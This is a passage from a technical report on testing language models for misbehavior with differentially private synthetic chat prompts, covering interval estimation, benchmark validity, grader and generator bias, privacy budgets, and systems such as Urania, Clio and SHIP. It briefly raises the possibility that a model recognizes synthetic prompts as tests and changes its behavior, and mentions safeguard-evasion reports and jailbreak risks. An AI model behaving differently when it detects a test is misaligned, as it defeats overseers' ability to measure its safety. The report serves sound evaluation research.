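The formula subtracts $\bar v$ because $b$ already includes the chance variation within each dataset. Suppose 20 synthetic sets of 100,000 prompts average 30 failures each, with a variance of 90 between sets. An ordinary analysis of each set would give a variance of about 30, so $T = 1.05 \times 90 - 30 = 64.5$. The resulting 95% interval is roughly 12 to 48 failures per 100,000. Pooling all two million prompts and analyzing them as real data would give an interval of 28 to 32.

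On census data about 46,043 people, this method was the only one compared that gave consistently accurate intervals. At epsilon = 1, they were not much wider than intervals from the real data. The method took up to ten hours, compared with 15 seconds for an ordinary generator.

The method is hard to apply to text. Räisä and colleagues implemented it only for tables with a fixed set of categories. A language model trained with DP-SGD has no short list of noisy counts from which to work out a range of plausible generators. Drawing 20 prompt sets from the same trained model is no substitute, because they all share the same training noise, which makes $b$ about equal to $\bar v$ and $T$ close to zero.

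The method also assumes that the generator doesn't bias the result. If the generator never writes the dialysis patient's question, no interval can correct for the omission. Methods for tables can lose such cases too. *Workload-Preserving Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Causal Inference via Maximum-Entropy Calibration* (2026), which uses the same approach to estimate treatment effects, includes an option to discard measurements that are small compared with their noise. Counts of rare categories would be among the first discarded.

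Using a generator's past errors may be more practical for text. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) measures how wrong a generator was on earlier tasks with known answers and uses those errors to set the interval for a new task. The researchers tested this method on opinion surveys and on AI evaluations with an automatic rater.

A simple way for a developer to set the margin of error for a new model is to compare the real and synthetic rates for 19 earlier models and use the largest difference. If the new model is no different in kind from the earlier ones, this margin will be wide enough 95% of the time. That assumption would fail if, for example, the new model were the first to recognize the synthetic prompts as a test.

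### Whether generated tests rank language models correctly

Several studies have compared human-written tests for language models with generated ones. Their generators did not use privacy noise, and adding it could only increase the errors the studies found.

In *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) collected answers to five policy questions from over 1,000 people. They had language models write synthetic answers based on the points people had made. Twenty models, possibly including some that wrote the synthetic answers, had to list the main points in each collection and identify which answers made each point.

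When models listed the points in the answers, the share they found in synthetic answers correlated well with the share they found in human answers (0.71). Scores were 0.1 to 0.2 higher on synthetic answers, probably because those were less varied. When models matched points to individual answers, the correlation was only 0.13, which is indistinguishable from zero. One model found 42% of the matches in human answers and 1% in synthetic ones.

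Francis and colleagues suspect that the language models sometimes left out points they had been told to include, which made the answer key wrong. A safety test could have a similar problem if the developer groups results by the labels used to generate the prompts. A prompt generated under the label "medicines in pregnancy" may not mention pregnancy, so the developer should group results by what the finished prompts say.

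Overall rankings can also look better than the detailed results. In *YourBench* (2025), researchers used Wikipedia articles to generate new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested eight models. The generated questions seemed harder, but the paper reports that they preserved the models' overall order perfectly. Across individual pairs of a model and a subject, the correlation was only 0.30. (The overall result has seven data points, although the study tested eight models, so it is unclear exactly what the perfect correlation compares.)

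The results also depend on which model generates the test. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) reports a rank correlation with human-written tests of 0.92 when Llama 4 Maverick wrote the questions and 0.74 when GPT-4.1 mini did. GPT-4.1 mini's tests also overestimated the models' ability. Similarly, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) found that generated versions of two reading tests were often valid but easier for models than the originals. YourBench's questions, by contrast, were harder, so a developer can't apply a standard correction to rates from generated tests.

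Results are least encouraging for systems that search a collection of documents and have a language model answer from what they find. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) kept the search the same and compared five language models. The models' rankings on synthetic and human questions differed substantially, and Kendall's tau between the two rankings was sometimes negative. However, the comparison was small, with only five models and about 100 questions per dataset.

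A film review experiment by Kurakin and colleagues comes closer to the proposed use, because its synthetic text was differentially private. They trained classifiers with many settings and ranked the settings by accuracy on synthetic reviews. At epsilon = 1, this ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the ranking on real test reviews, compared with 0.96 when they used real reviews throughout.

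Agreement about the best settings was much weaker. On a measure that gives most weight to the top quarter of the ranking, synthetic reviews scored 0.29 and real ones 0.56, where 1 means identical. This made little difference in practice, because the settings that ranked highest on synthetic reviews all reached about 90% accuracy on real reviews. The high overall correlation may mostly reflect how easy it is to tell bad settings from good ones, whereas a safety laboratory often has to compare models that are all fairly good.

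None of these studies tests whether language models misbehave at the same rates, or rank in the same order, on DP synthetic chat prompts as on the real ones. Yu et al. and Bao et al. made DP versions of real chatbot requests, but they measured similarity, coverage and usefulness for training.

### Biases from the generator and the grader

A generated test can favor the model that wrote it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had language models write texts for translation and grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first, even where the other models agreed on a different order. Writing the texts and grading the translations each contributed to the bias, and doing both made it stronger. Making the texts more varied only partly reduced the bias, which also appeared in an open-ended chat task.

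The bias doesn't always favor the related model. *Silencer* (2025) formally defines this bias for generated benchmarks and reports that some models did worse than expected on them.

This bias matters because a developer may build the generator from one of its own models and then use the synthetic prompts to compare its newest model with a competitor's. The bias could be stronger under strict privacy, since a generator that learns little from the logs will produce prompts more like those of the model it started from.

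Developers can measure how much a synthetic set favors model $j$ over the other $K-1$ models:

$$\beta_j = \ln\frac{r_j^{\text{syn}}}{r_j^{\text{real}}} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \ln\frac{r_k^{\text{syn}}}{r_k^{\text{real}}} .$$

A negative value means the set makes model $j$ look safer than it should, relative to the others. In the opening example, set 2 gives model C a value of −0.75, so C's rate looks about half as high as it should relative to the other two. Missing prompts caused that bias, not a relationship between C and the generator. To tell these causes apart, the developer could build two generators from unrelated base models. If each generator's test set makes the models related to that generator look safer than they should, the relationship is probably the cause.

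Models may also differ in how often they recognize synthetic prompts as tests. If only one model recognizes them and changes its behavior, the ranking can change even when the prompts cover the right subjects. The developer therefore needs to run the recognition check described earlier with every model in the comparison.

Graders can make different mistakes on real and synthetic conversations. Suppose a model's true misbehavior rate is 0.1% on both sets, and the grader catches 90% of the failures. If the grader also wrongly flags 0.02% of the good replies to real prompts, the measured rate is 0.11%. If unnatural wording makes it wrongly flag 0.1% of the good replies to synthetic prompts, the measured rate there is 0.19%, about 70% higher, although the model misbehaves equally often on both sets. Human checks of replies from both sets can reveal this difference in grader errors.

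### A protocol for the log holder

A developer with access to the logs could test a generator as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, choose the models, fault categories, grader and number of prompts, and decide what will count as agreement. Include at least eight models, some of them unrelated to the generator.
2. Cap the conversations per user, then randomly assign each user to one of three parts. Use part 1 to fit the generator and parts 2 and 3 only for testing.
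3. Fit the generator to part 1 several times from scratch, with new noise each time, and draw a synthetic set from each fit. Take the settings from experiments on public data.
4. Have the public base model write another set of prompts without any access to the logs.
5. Run every model on all the sets in the same environment. Have one fixed grader mark the replies without knowing where the prompts came from.
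6. Have people check a random sample of flagged and unflagged replies from each set.

Comparing the two real test parts shows how much agreement is possible. If a model has a fault in 3 of every 100,000 replies and each part has 500,000 prompts, we expect 15 faults per part, and the two counts will typically differ by a factor of about 1.4 by chance alone. If a synthetic set gives a rate within this factor of the real one, the test can't detect any closer agreement.

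The prompts written without the logs are the baseline. If their results match those from the real prompts as closely as the synthetic set's results do, the logs have added nothing useful.

The developer should report the ratio of the synthetic rate to the real one for each model and fault, and how much that ratio varies across the separately fitted generators. They should also report how often the synthetic set correctly identifies the worse of two models, with results for small and large gaps listed separately. A set that detects threefold changes but not 1.2-fold ones could still be useful for catching serious regressions.

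Comparing rankings requires enough models to make chance agreement unlikely. With five models and no ties, a random order has about a 12% chance of reaching a Kendall's tau of at least 0.6. With eight, the chance is under 2%. The developer should also rank the models on each fault separately.

All of these results need to be broken down by how rare the request is. The developer can group prompts by how many conversations in the log make a similar request, for example fewer than 20, 20 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and more. The rarest groups will have too few failures to estimate a rate, so the developer can instead check, for each failure found on the real prompts, whether any synthetic prompt also triggers it. If the synthetic set matches the real failure rates for common requests but misses most failures in the rare groups, testers can use it to measure failures on common requests but not to rule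 out failures on rare ones.

### The privacy cost of publishing the comparison

Testing models on the synthetic prompts causes no further privacy loss, but every result from the real prompts is a new statistic about private conversations. Counting 20 faults for each of eight models gives 160 counts. If each user contributes one prompt, that prompt could in principle change all 160. Laplace noise at epsilon = 1 would then give each count a 95% range of about ±480, which would hide most faults.

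Counting at most one fault per reply narrows the range of the noise to about ±24, because one prompt can then change only eight counts, one for each model. With that much noise, a count of 300 would be informative but a count of 30 would not. Allowing five prompts per user would widen the range to ±120.

Publishing only a summary doesn't necessarily use less privacy budget. Suppose the developer wants to report how many of the 20 faults have synthetic rates close to the real ones. Under the same rule, one prompt could change whether as many as eight of them count as close, so the added noise would be too large for the total to be useful. It is better to add noise to the counts and calculate the ratios, directions, rankings and everything else from them, which uses no further privacy budget. The developer should also use the noisy counts, not the exact ones, to decide whether to release the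 synthetic set.

Separating the users into three parts keeps these privacy losses from adding up, because users in part 1 incur only the loss from the generator and users in parts 2 and 3 incur only the loss from the comparison. The drawback is that the generator has fewer conversations to learn from, as when an audit sets aside a control group.

Repeated fitting increases the total privacy loss, because the losses from all the generators fitted to part 1 add up. The developer could instead estimate the variation between fits on a public collection such as LMSYS-Chat-1M and fit a generator to the private logs only once. Outside researchers could run the whole protocol on the same collection and publish exact results.

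## Releasing rates and summaries instead of prompts, and mixed designs

A developer willing to publish noisy counts from its real logs might not need a synthetic test set. It could run the test internally and release only the misbehavior rates, or release a differentially private summary of what users ask for. It could also split its privacy budget between releases like these and synthetic prompts.

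### Noisy rates from an internal test

Suppose a developer replays one million real conversations to a candidate model, as OpenAI does in Deployment Simulation, and a grader checks one reply per conversation for 20 faults. The developer then adds Laplace noise to the 20 counts, with a total epsilon of 1 for each conversation, and publishes them.

If a reply can show all 20 faults, each published count has a 95% range of ±60. (Gaussian noise would reduce this to about ±37 at delta = $10^{-6}$.) If the grader records only the most serious fault in each reply, the range shrinks to ±3.

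The table uses the rates of three faults in real use of GPT-5.4 and adds the 30 dangerous answers to pregnant dialysis patients. Chance variation is the most a count would differ from its expected value in another million conversations, again with 95% probability.

| Fault | Expected count | Chance variation | Noise, up to 20 faults per reply | Noise, one fault per reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
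| Lying about tools | 2,068 | ±89 | ±60 | ±3 |
| Hate | 390 | ±39 | ±60 | ±3 |
| Help with violent crime | 159 | ±25 | ±60 | ±3 |
| Dangerous advice on dialysis | 30 | ±11 | ±60 | ±3 |

With one fault per reply, the privacy guarantee barely reduces accuracy. Even a guarantee covering users with up to five conversations each would widen the noise to only ±15.

Noisy rates also include failures whose cause nobody has guessed. If the model gives dangerous medical advice in 130 replies, 30 of them to dialysis patients, the published count will be close to 130. The count from a synthetic set that lost the dialysis questions would be about 100.

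But outsiders would see only the number. They couldn't read the prompts to find out that dialysis patients were involved, apply their own grader, or test a model that comes out next year. The developer would have to run every new test, and each would use more of the privacy budget. Using new conversations for each test would keep privacy loss from adding up for any single conversation, but it would still add up for users who keep chatting.

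Badly worded questions are also hard to detect when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a 2026 pilot with researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations per study, and saw only the categories and percentages. They tried their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

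Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a question can exaggerate harm if it makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, because Claude will find one, however minor. A misbehavior grader therefore needs the option of answering "none".

Outsiders would also have to trust that the developer ran the agreed test, though secure hardware might help. The system in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) combines language models and DP with processors that isolate a computation from the company running it. Outsiders can check whether the system violates its privacy properties, even without the company's cooperation. A similar setup might let a laboratory confirm which grader the developer used, but it wouldn't prove that the logs were complete.

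Google has released noisy rates from private conversations. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM ...* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a language model answered 21 yes-or-no questions about each of 2.1 million Gemini conversations, such as whether the user asked for different lighting. The researchers saw no individual prompts or images. The study describes how people use image tools and doesn't test the model's safety.

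Its statistics together have an epsilon of at most 0.04 per conversation. This very strict limit comes from random sampling as well as noise. Sampling lowers epsilon because an attacker doesn't know whether a given conversation was in the sample. If the sample contained 1% of all conversations, for example, an analysis with an epsilon of about 1.6 on the sample would have an overall epsilon of 0.04.

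The study also shows that such rates provide little information about rare behavior. Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations, and humor and meme formats were too rare in marketing conversations to appear in the results.

### Private summaries of what users ask

Noisy rates work only for questions that someone has thought to ask. A summary of the logs could suggest new questions. Urania, Google's system for summarizing chatbot use, produces one as follows:

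1. A language model describes each conversation in one sentence, and an embedding model turns the sentence into numbers.
2. A DP clustering program finds the centers of groups of similar conversations. It releases only the centers, and then each conversation joins the group with the nearest center.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that appear too small.
4. In each remaining group, a language model reads a sample of the conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most common ones.
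5. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

The keyword list comes either from public data or from the private selection step described earlier.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured what share of the topics found by a similar non-private pipeline also appeared in Urania's summaries. The share was 72% at a total epsilon of 17, 46% at 14, 27% at 8 and 8% at 5, where the total includes the budget for group sizes and keywords. As epsilon fell from 17 to 5, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. If 300 groups covered a million conversations, the average group would contain more than 3,000, so 30 dialysis questions would have almost no chance of getting their own group.

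A language model still preferred the private summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because frequent keywords make for concise titles. But one conversation in which a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian was placed under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice such losses more readily than a language model does.

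In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025), Google also cites an attack that did worse against Urania than against the non-private pipeline, with an AUC of 0.53 compared with 0.58. This is weak evidence, because with 200 runs per pipeline a difference of this size could easily be chance. Urania's privacy proof is a stronger argument, but it covers only single conversations. Extending it to everything a user wrote remains an open problem.

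### Clio and safeguards without a formal guarantee

Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, is the tool used in the pilot with outside researchers. Claude answers questions about each conversation and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar answers, drops groups with too few conversations or users, and has Claude describe the rest. Another model checks the descriptions for private information.

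Clio adds no noise, so it can keep more detail than Urania, but its design does not limit how much one conversation can affect a description. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical chats mixed with real ones from WildChat. An attacker who could add conversations to the data and already knew a few facts about a target recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The automatic privacy check failed to detect major leaks.

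Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, since the attacker wouldn't know a study's questions or dates in advance and random sampling would have to select the planted conversations. The company gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to attack the pilot's data, but they couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out attackers who plant conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances could learn a study's design. DP has an advantage here because its guarantee holds whatever else is in the log, including planted conversations.

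Exact percentages can also reveal a number the company meant to hide. If 70 out of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium frustration, the remaining one must show high frustration, even if the release omits that category. Anthropic treats this as a privacy violation only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group. Adding noise to the percentages would leave an attacker unsure whether the high-frustration conversation existed.

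Some omissions have nothing to do with privacy. Anthropic removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study because they described how users got around its safeguards. This is sensible for a public release, but a safety tester would particularly want to see those groups. A public set of synthetic prompts would raise the same problem, since it might contain working jailbreaks.

### Tables and certified statements

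*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions analysts want to answer. A language model identifies the attributes those questions need, such as the user's task and the kind of answer the assistant gave. It then sorts conversations into increasingly narrow categories for each attribute. The system keeps categories whose noisy counts pass a threshold, and another model suggests categories that might be missing. Finally, AIM, the method for private tables that Capital One's researchers used, produces a synthetic table with one row per imaginary conversation.

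A language model then answered questions about WildChat using only each system's output. At epsilon = 1, it answered 63.0% correctly with SHIP, 45.3% with the best alternative and 6.0% with Urania. The test favors SHIP, because Urania was not designed to answer such questions and the correct answers came from a category system with the same three levels as SHIP's. A larger privacy budget did not raise SHIP's accuracy, which was 53.3% at epsilon = 5 and 58.7% at epsilon = 10.

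Small topics remain a problem for SHIP because it divides its privacy budget among all attributes and levels. With five attributes and three levels, the noise at each step is about $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ times as large as for a single step, and the threshold rises by at least as much. A model suggests extra categories that fill some gaps, but these reflect the model's predictions and would probably not include a new jailbreak phrase.

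SHIP also failed to reproduce the order of topics in long conversations. At epsilon = 10, its table contained too many short sequences and lost the longer ones, even though the individual topics in them could be common. Long sequences of tool calls would probably have the same problem.

Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, address a different weakness of private text, which is that readers can't tell whether a claim in it reflects the data or the model's imagination. PrivCert starts from a list of statements written without access to the logs. For each, it counts the records that support the statement, adds noise, and subtracts a safety margin. It publishes the statement only if the result is above a chosen threshold. Measured in conversations, the margin is

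$$\frac{\ln(1/(2\beta))}{\varepsilon_s},$$

where $\varepsilon_s$ is the budget for one statement and $\beta$ is the accepted chance that the published lower bound is too high.

For a single statement at epsilon = 1 and $\beta$ = 5%, the margin is 2.3 conversations, so PrivCert could usually confirm that at least 25 people had asked the dialysis question. If 200 statements share a total epsilon of 10, the margin grows to 46, and PrivCert has only about a 22% chance of confirming that anyone asked it. Takahashi and Hiraoka prove that when delta is zero and statements can overlap freely, any method's margin must grow in proportion to the number of statements.

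The WildChat experiment with PrivCert used a threshold of 5% of records, far above the frequency of anything rare. The share of candidate statements that PrivCert published rose from 5.1% at epsilon = 1 to 27.4% at epsilon = 20. The chance of publishing any given unsupported statement stayed below 5%. But so few statements passed at epsilon = 1 that about 30% of the published ones were unsupported, compared with 0.4% at epsilon = 20.

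In one experiment, checking statements against DP synthetic data with a threshold of 10% accepted 9.2% of the statements that the real data didn't support, compared with 0.1% for PrivCert applied directly to the real data. The synthetic data came from a method like Aug-PE, which selects a public model's texts by private voting. A developer who wants to tell testers how common a kind of request is should therefore count it in the real logs, even when a synthetic set is available.

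### Combining counts, synthetic prompts and expert cases

Counts are accurate for categories that someone has named, while synthetic prompts allow outsiders to test new models. A mixed design can use both:

1. Experts write a list of risky categories, and the developer publishes a noisy count of each, assigning every conversation to only one.
2. For common categories, a DP generator writes the prompts, using control codes to produce as many from each category as the test needs.
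3. For named categories that are too small for the generator to learn, a public model or an expert writes prompts from a description of the category.
4. Testers run a candidate model on all the prompts and weight each category by its share of the real logs.

If the developer uses an epsilon of 6 for the generator, 1 for the category counts and 1 for noisy misbehavior rates from its current model, the total epsilon is 8. Testers could also use those rates to check the synthetic prompts, by running the same model on them and comparing the results.

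Let $\hat w_c$ be the noisy share of category $c$ in the logs, and $\hat f_c$ the model's failure rate on the test prompts for that category. The overall rate is then

$$\hat r = \sum_c \hat w_c\,\hat f_c .$$

Here is an example with a million conversations and 100,000 test prompts:

| Category | Conversations in the log | Test prompts | Failures | Failure rate | Adds to the overall rate, per 100,000 |
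|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The drug in pregnancy with dialysis | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 3.0 |
| Other questions about medicines | 10,000 | 29,000 | 145 | 0.5% | 5.0 |
| Everything else | 989,970 | 70,000 | 7 | 0.01% | 9.9 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,152 | | 17.9 |

Without weights, the estimated failure rate would be 1,152 per 100,000, which is 64 times too high. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would have the right proportions, but it would contain about three dialysis questions, too few to show that the model fails on them every time.

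The weighted rate depends on accurate counts. With the sorting errors described earlier, the dialysis category would have a count of about 130 instead of 30. It would then add 13.0 instead of 3.0, and the overall rate would come out at 27.9, which is 56% too high. Privacy noise of ±3 conversations would change it by only 0.3. In general, a wrong share of $\hat w_c$ instead of $w_c$ causes an error of

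$$\sum_c (\hat w_c - w_c)\,f_c ,$$

so errors matter most in the categories where the model fails most often.

Employees could read the 130 conversations and remove the false matches before the program adds noise. This wouldn't weaken the DP guarantee as long as they judged each conversation by itself, but it would expose the conversations to people at the company.

The ordinary prompts are the largest source of chance error in this example. They produced only seven failures in 70,000 prompts, so their contribution to the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 20 per 100,000. Generating more of them would help only if the generator reproduces ordinary requests well.

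A correct weight also can't fix unrealistic prompts. Real patients might mention dialysis in passing or in an earlier message. If the experts who write the dialysis questions instead state the patient's condition clearly at the start, and the model fails on only 40% of them, the category would add 1.2 instead of 3.0.

When the logs contain too little data on a category to provide a useful count, testers should report failures on expert-written cases separately. A noisy count can still limit how much the category could add to the overall failure rate. If the noisy count is 2, the true count is probably no higher than 5. The category could then add at most 0.5 failures per 100,000 replies, even if the model fails every time. This limit doesn't account for how serious each failure would be.

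### Deployed systems

Apple and Google both use differential privacy on what people type, but neither company describes using the systems below to test model safety.

*Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* (2025) describes Apple's methods, including one that finds popular requests for Genmoji, custom emoji that users describe in words. Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of text, and each device sometimes gives a random answer instead of the true one. Apple can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it, so a question that 30 people asked would remain hidden.

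For longer texts, Apple uses a form of private evolution in which users' devices cast the votes. Apple sends embeddings of synthetic emails to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a sample of the owner's recent messages. Apple learns which synthetic emails get the most votes, but not how any one device voted.

Apple's synthetic emails come closest to the proposed use, because Apple uses them to test its models as well as to train them. However, Apple tests the quality of features such as email summaries, and the emails represent the most common topics. Apple's account gives no epsilon for either method, so outsiders can't judge how strong the privacy protection is.

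Google's keyboard project used synthetic text only for training. In *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve the small model that suggests the next word on a phone. A large language model selected web pages on subjects people might discuss on their phones, turned some of them into chats, and wrote other chats from scratch. None of this used private data, so it needed no privacy budget. Google applied DP afterward, when it continued training the small model on users' phones.

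Before that private training, the synthetic mixture improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% in the United States and 19.0% in India, relative to ordinary web text. But the chats written from scratch were less varied, containing only 79.3% of the words in the keyboard's 30,000-word vocabulary, compared with 99.6% for the web text. Combining the chats with the selected web pages gave the best results and raised vocabulary coverage to 99.9%.
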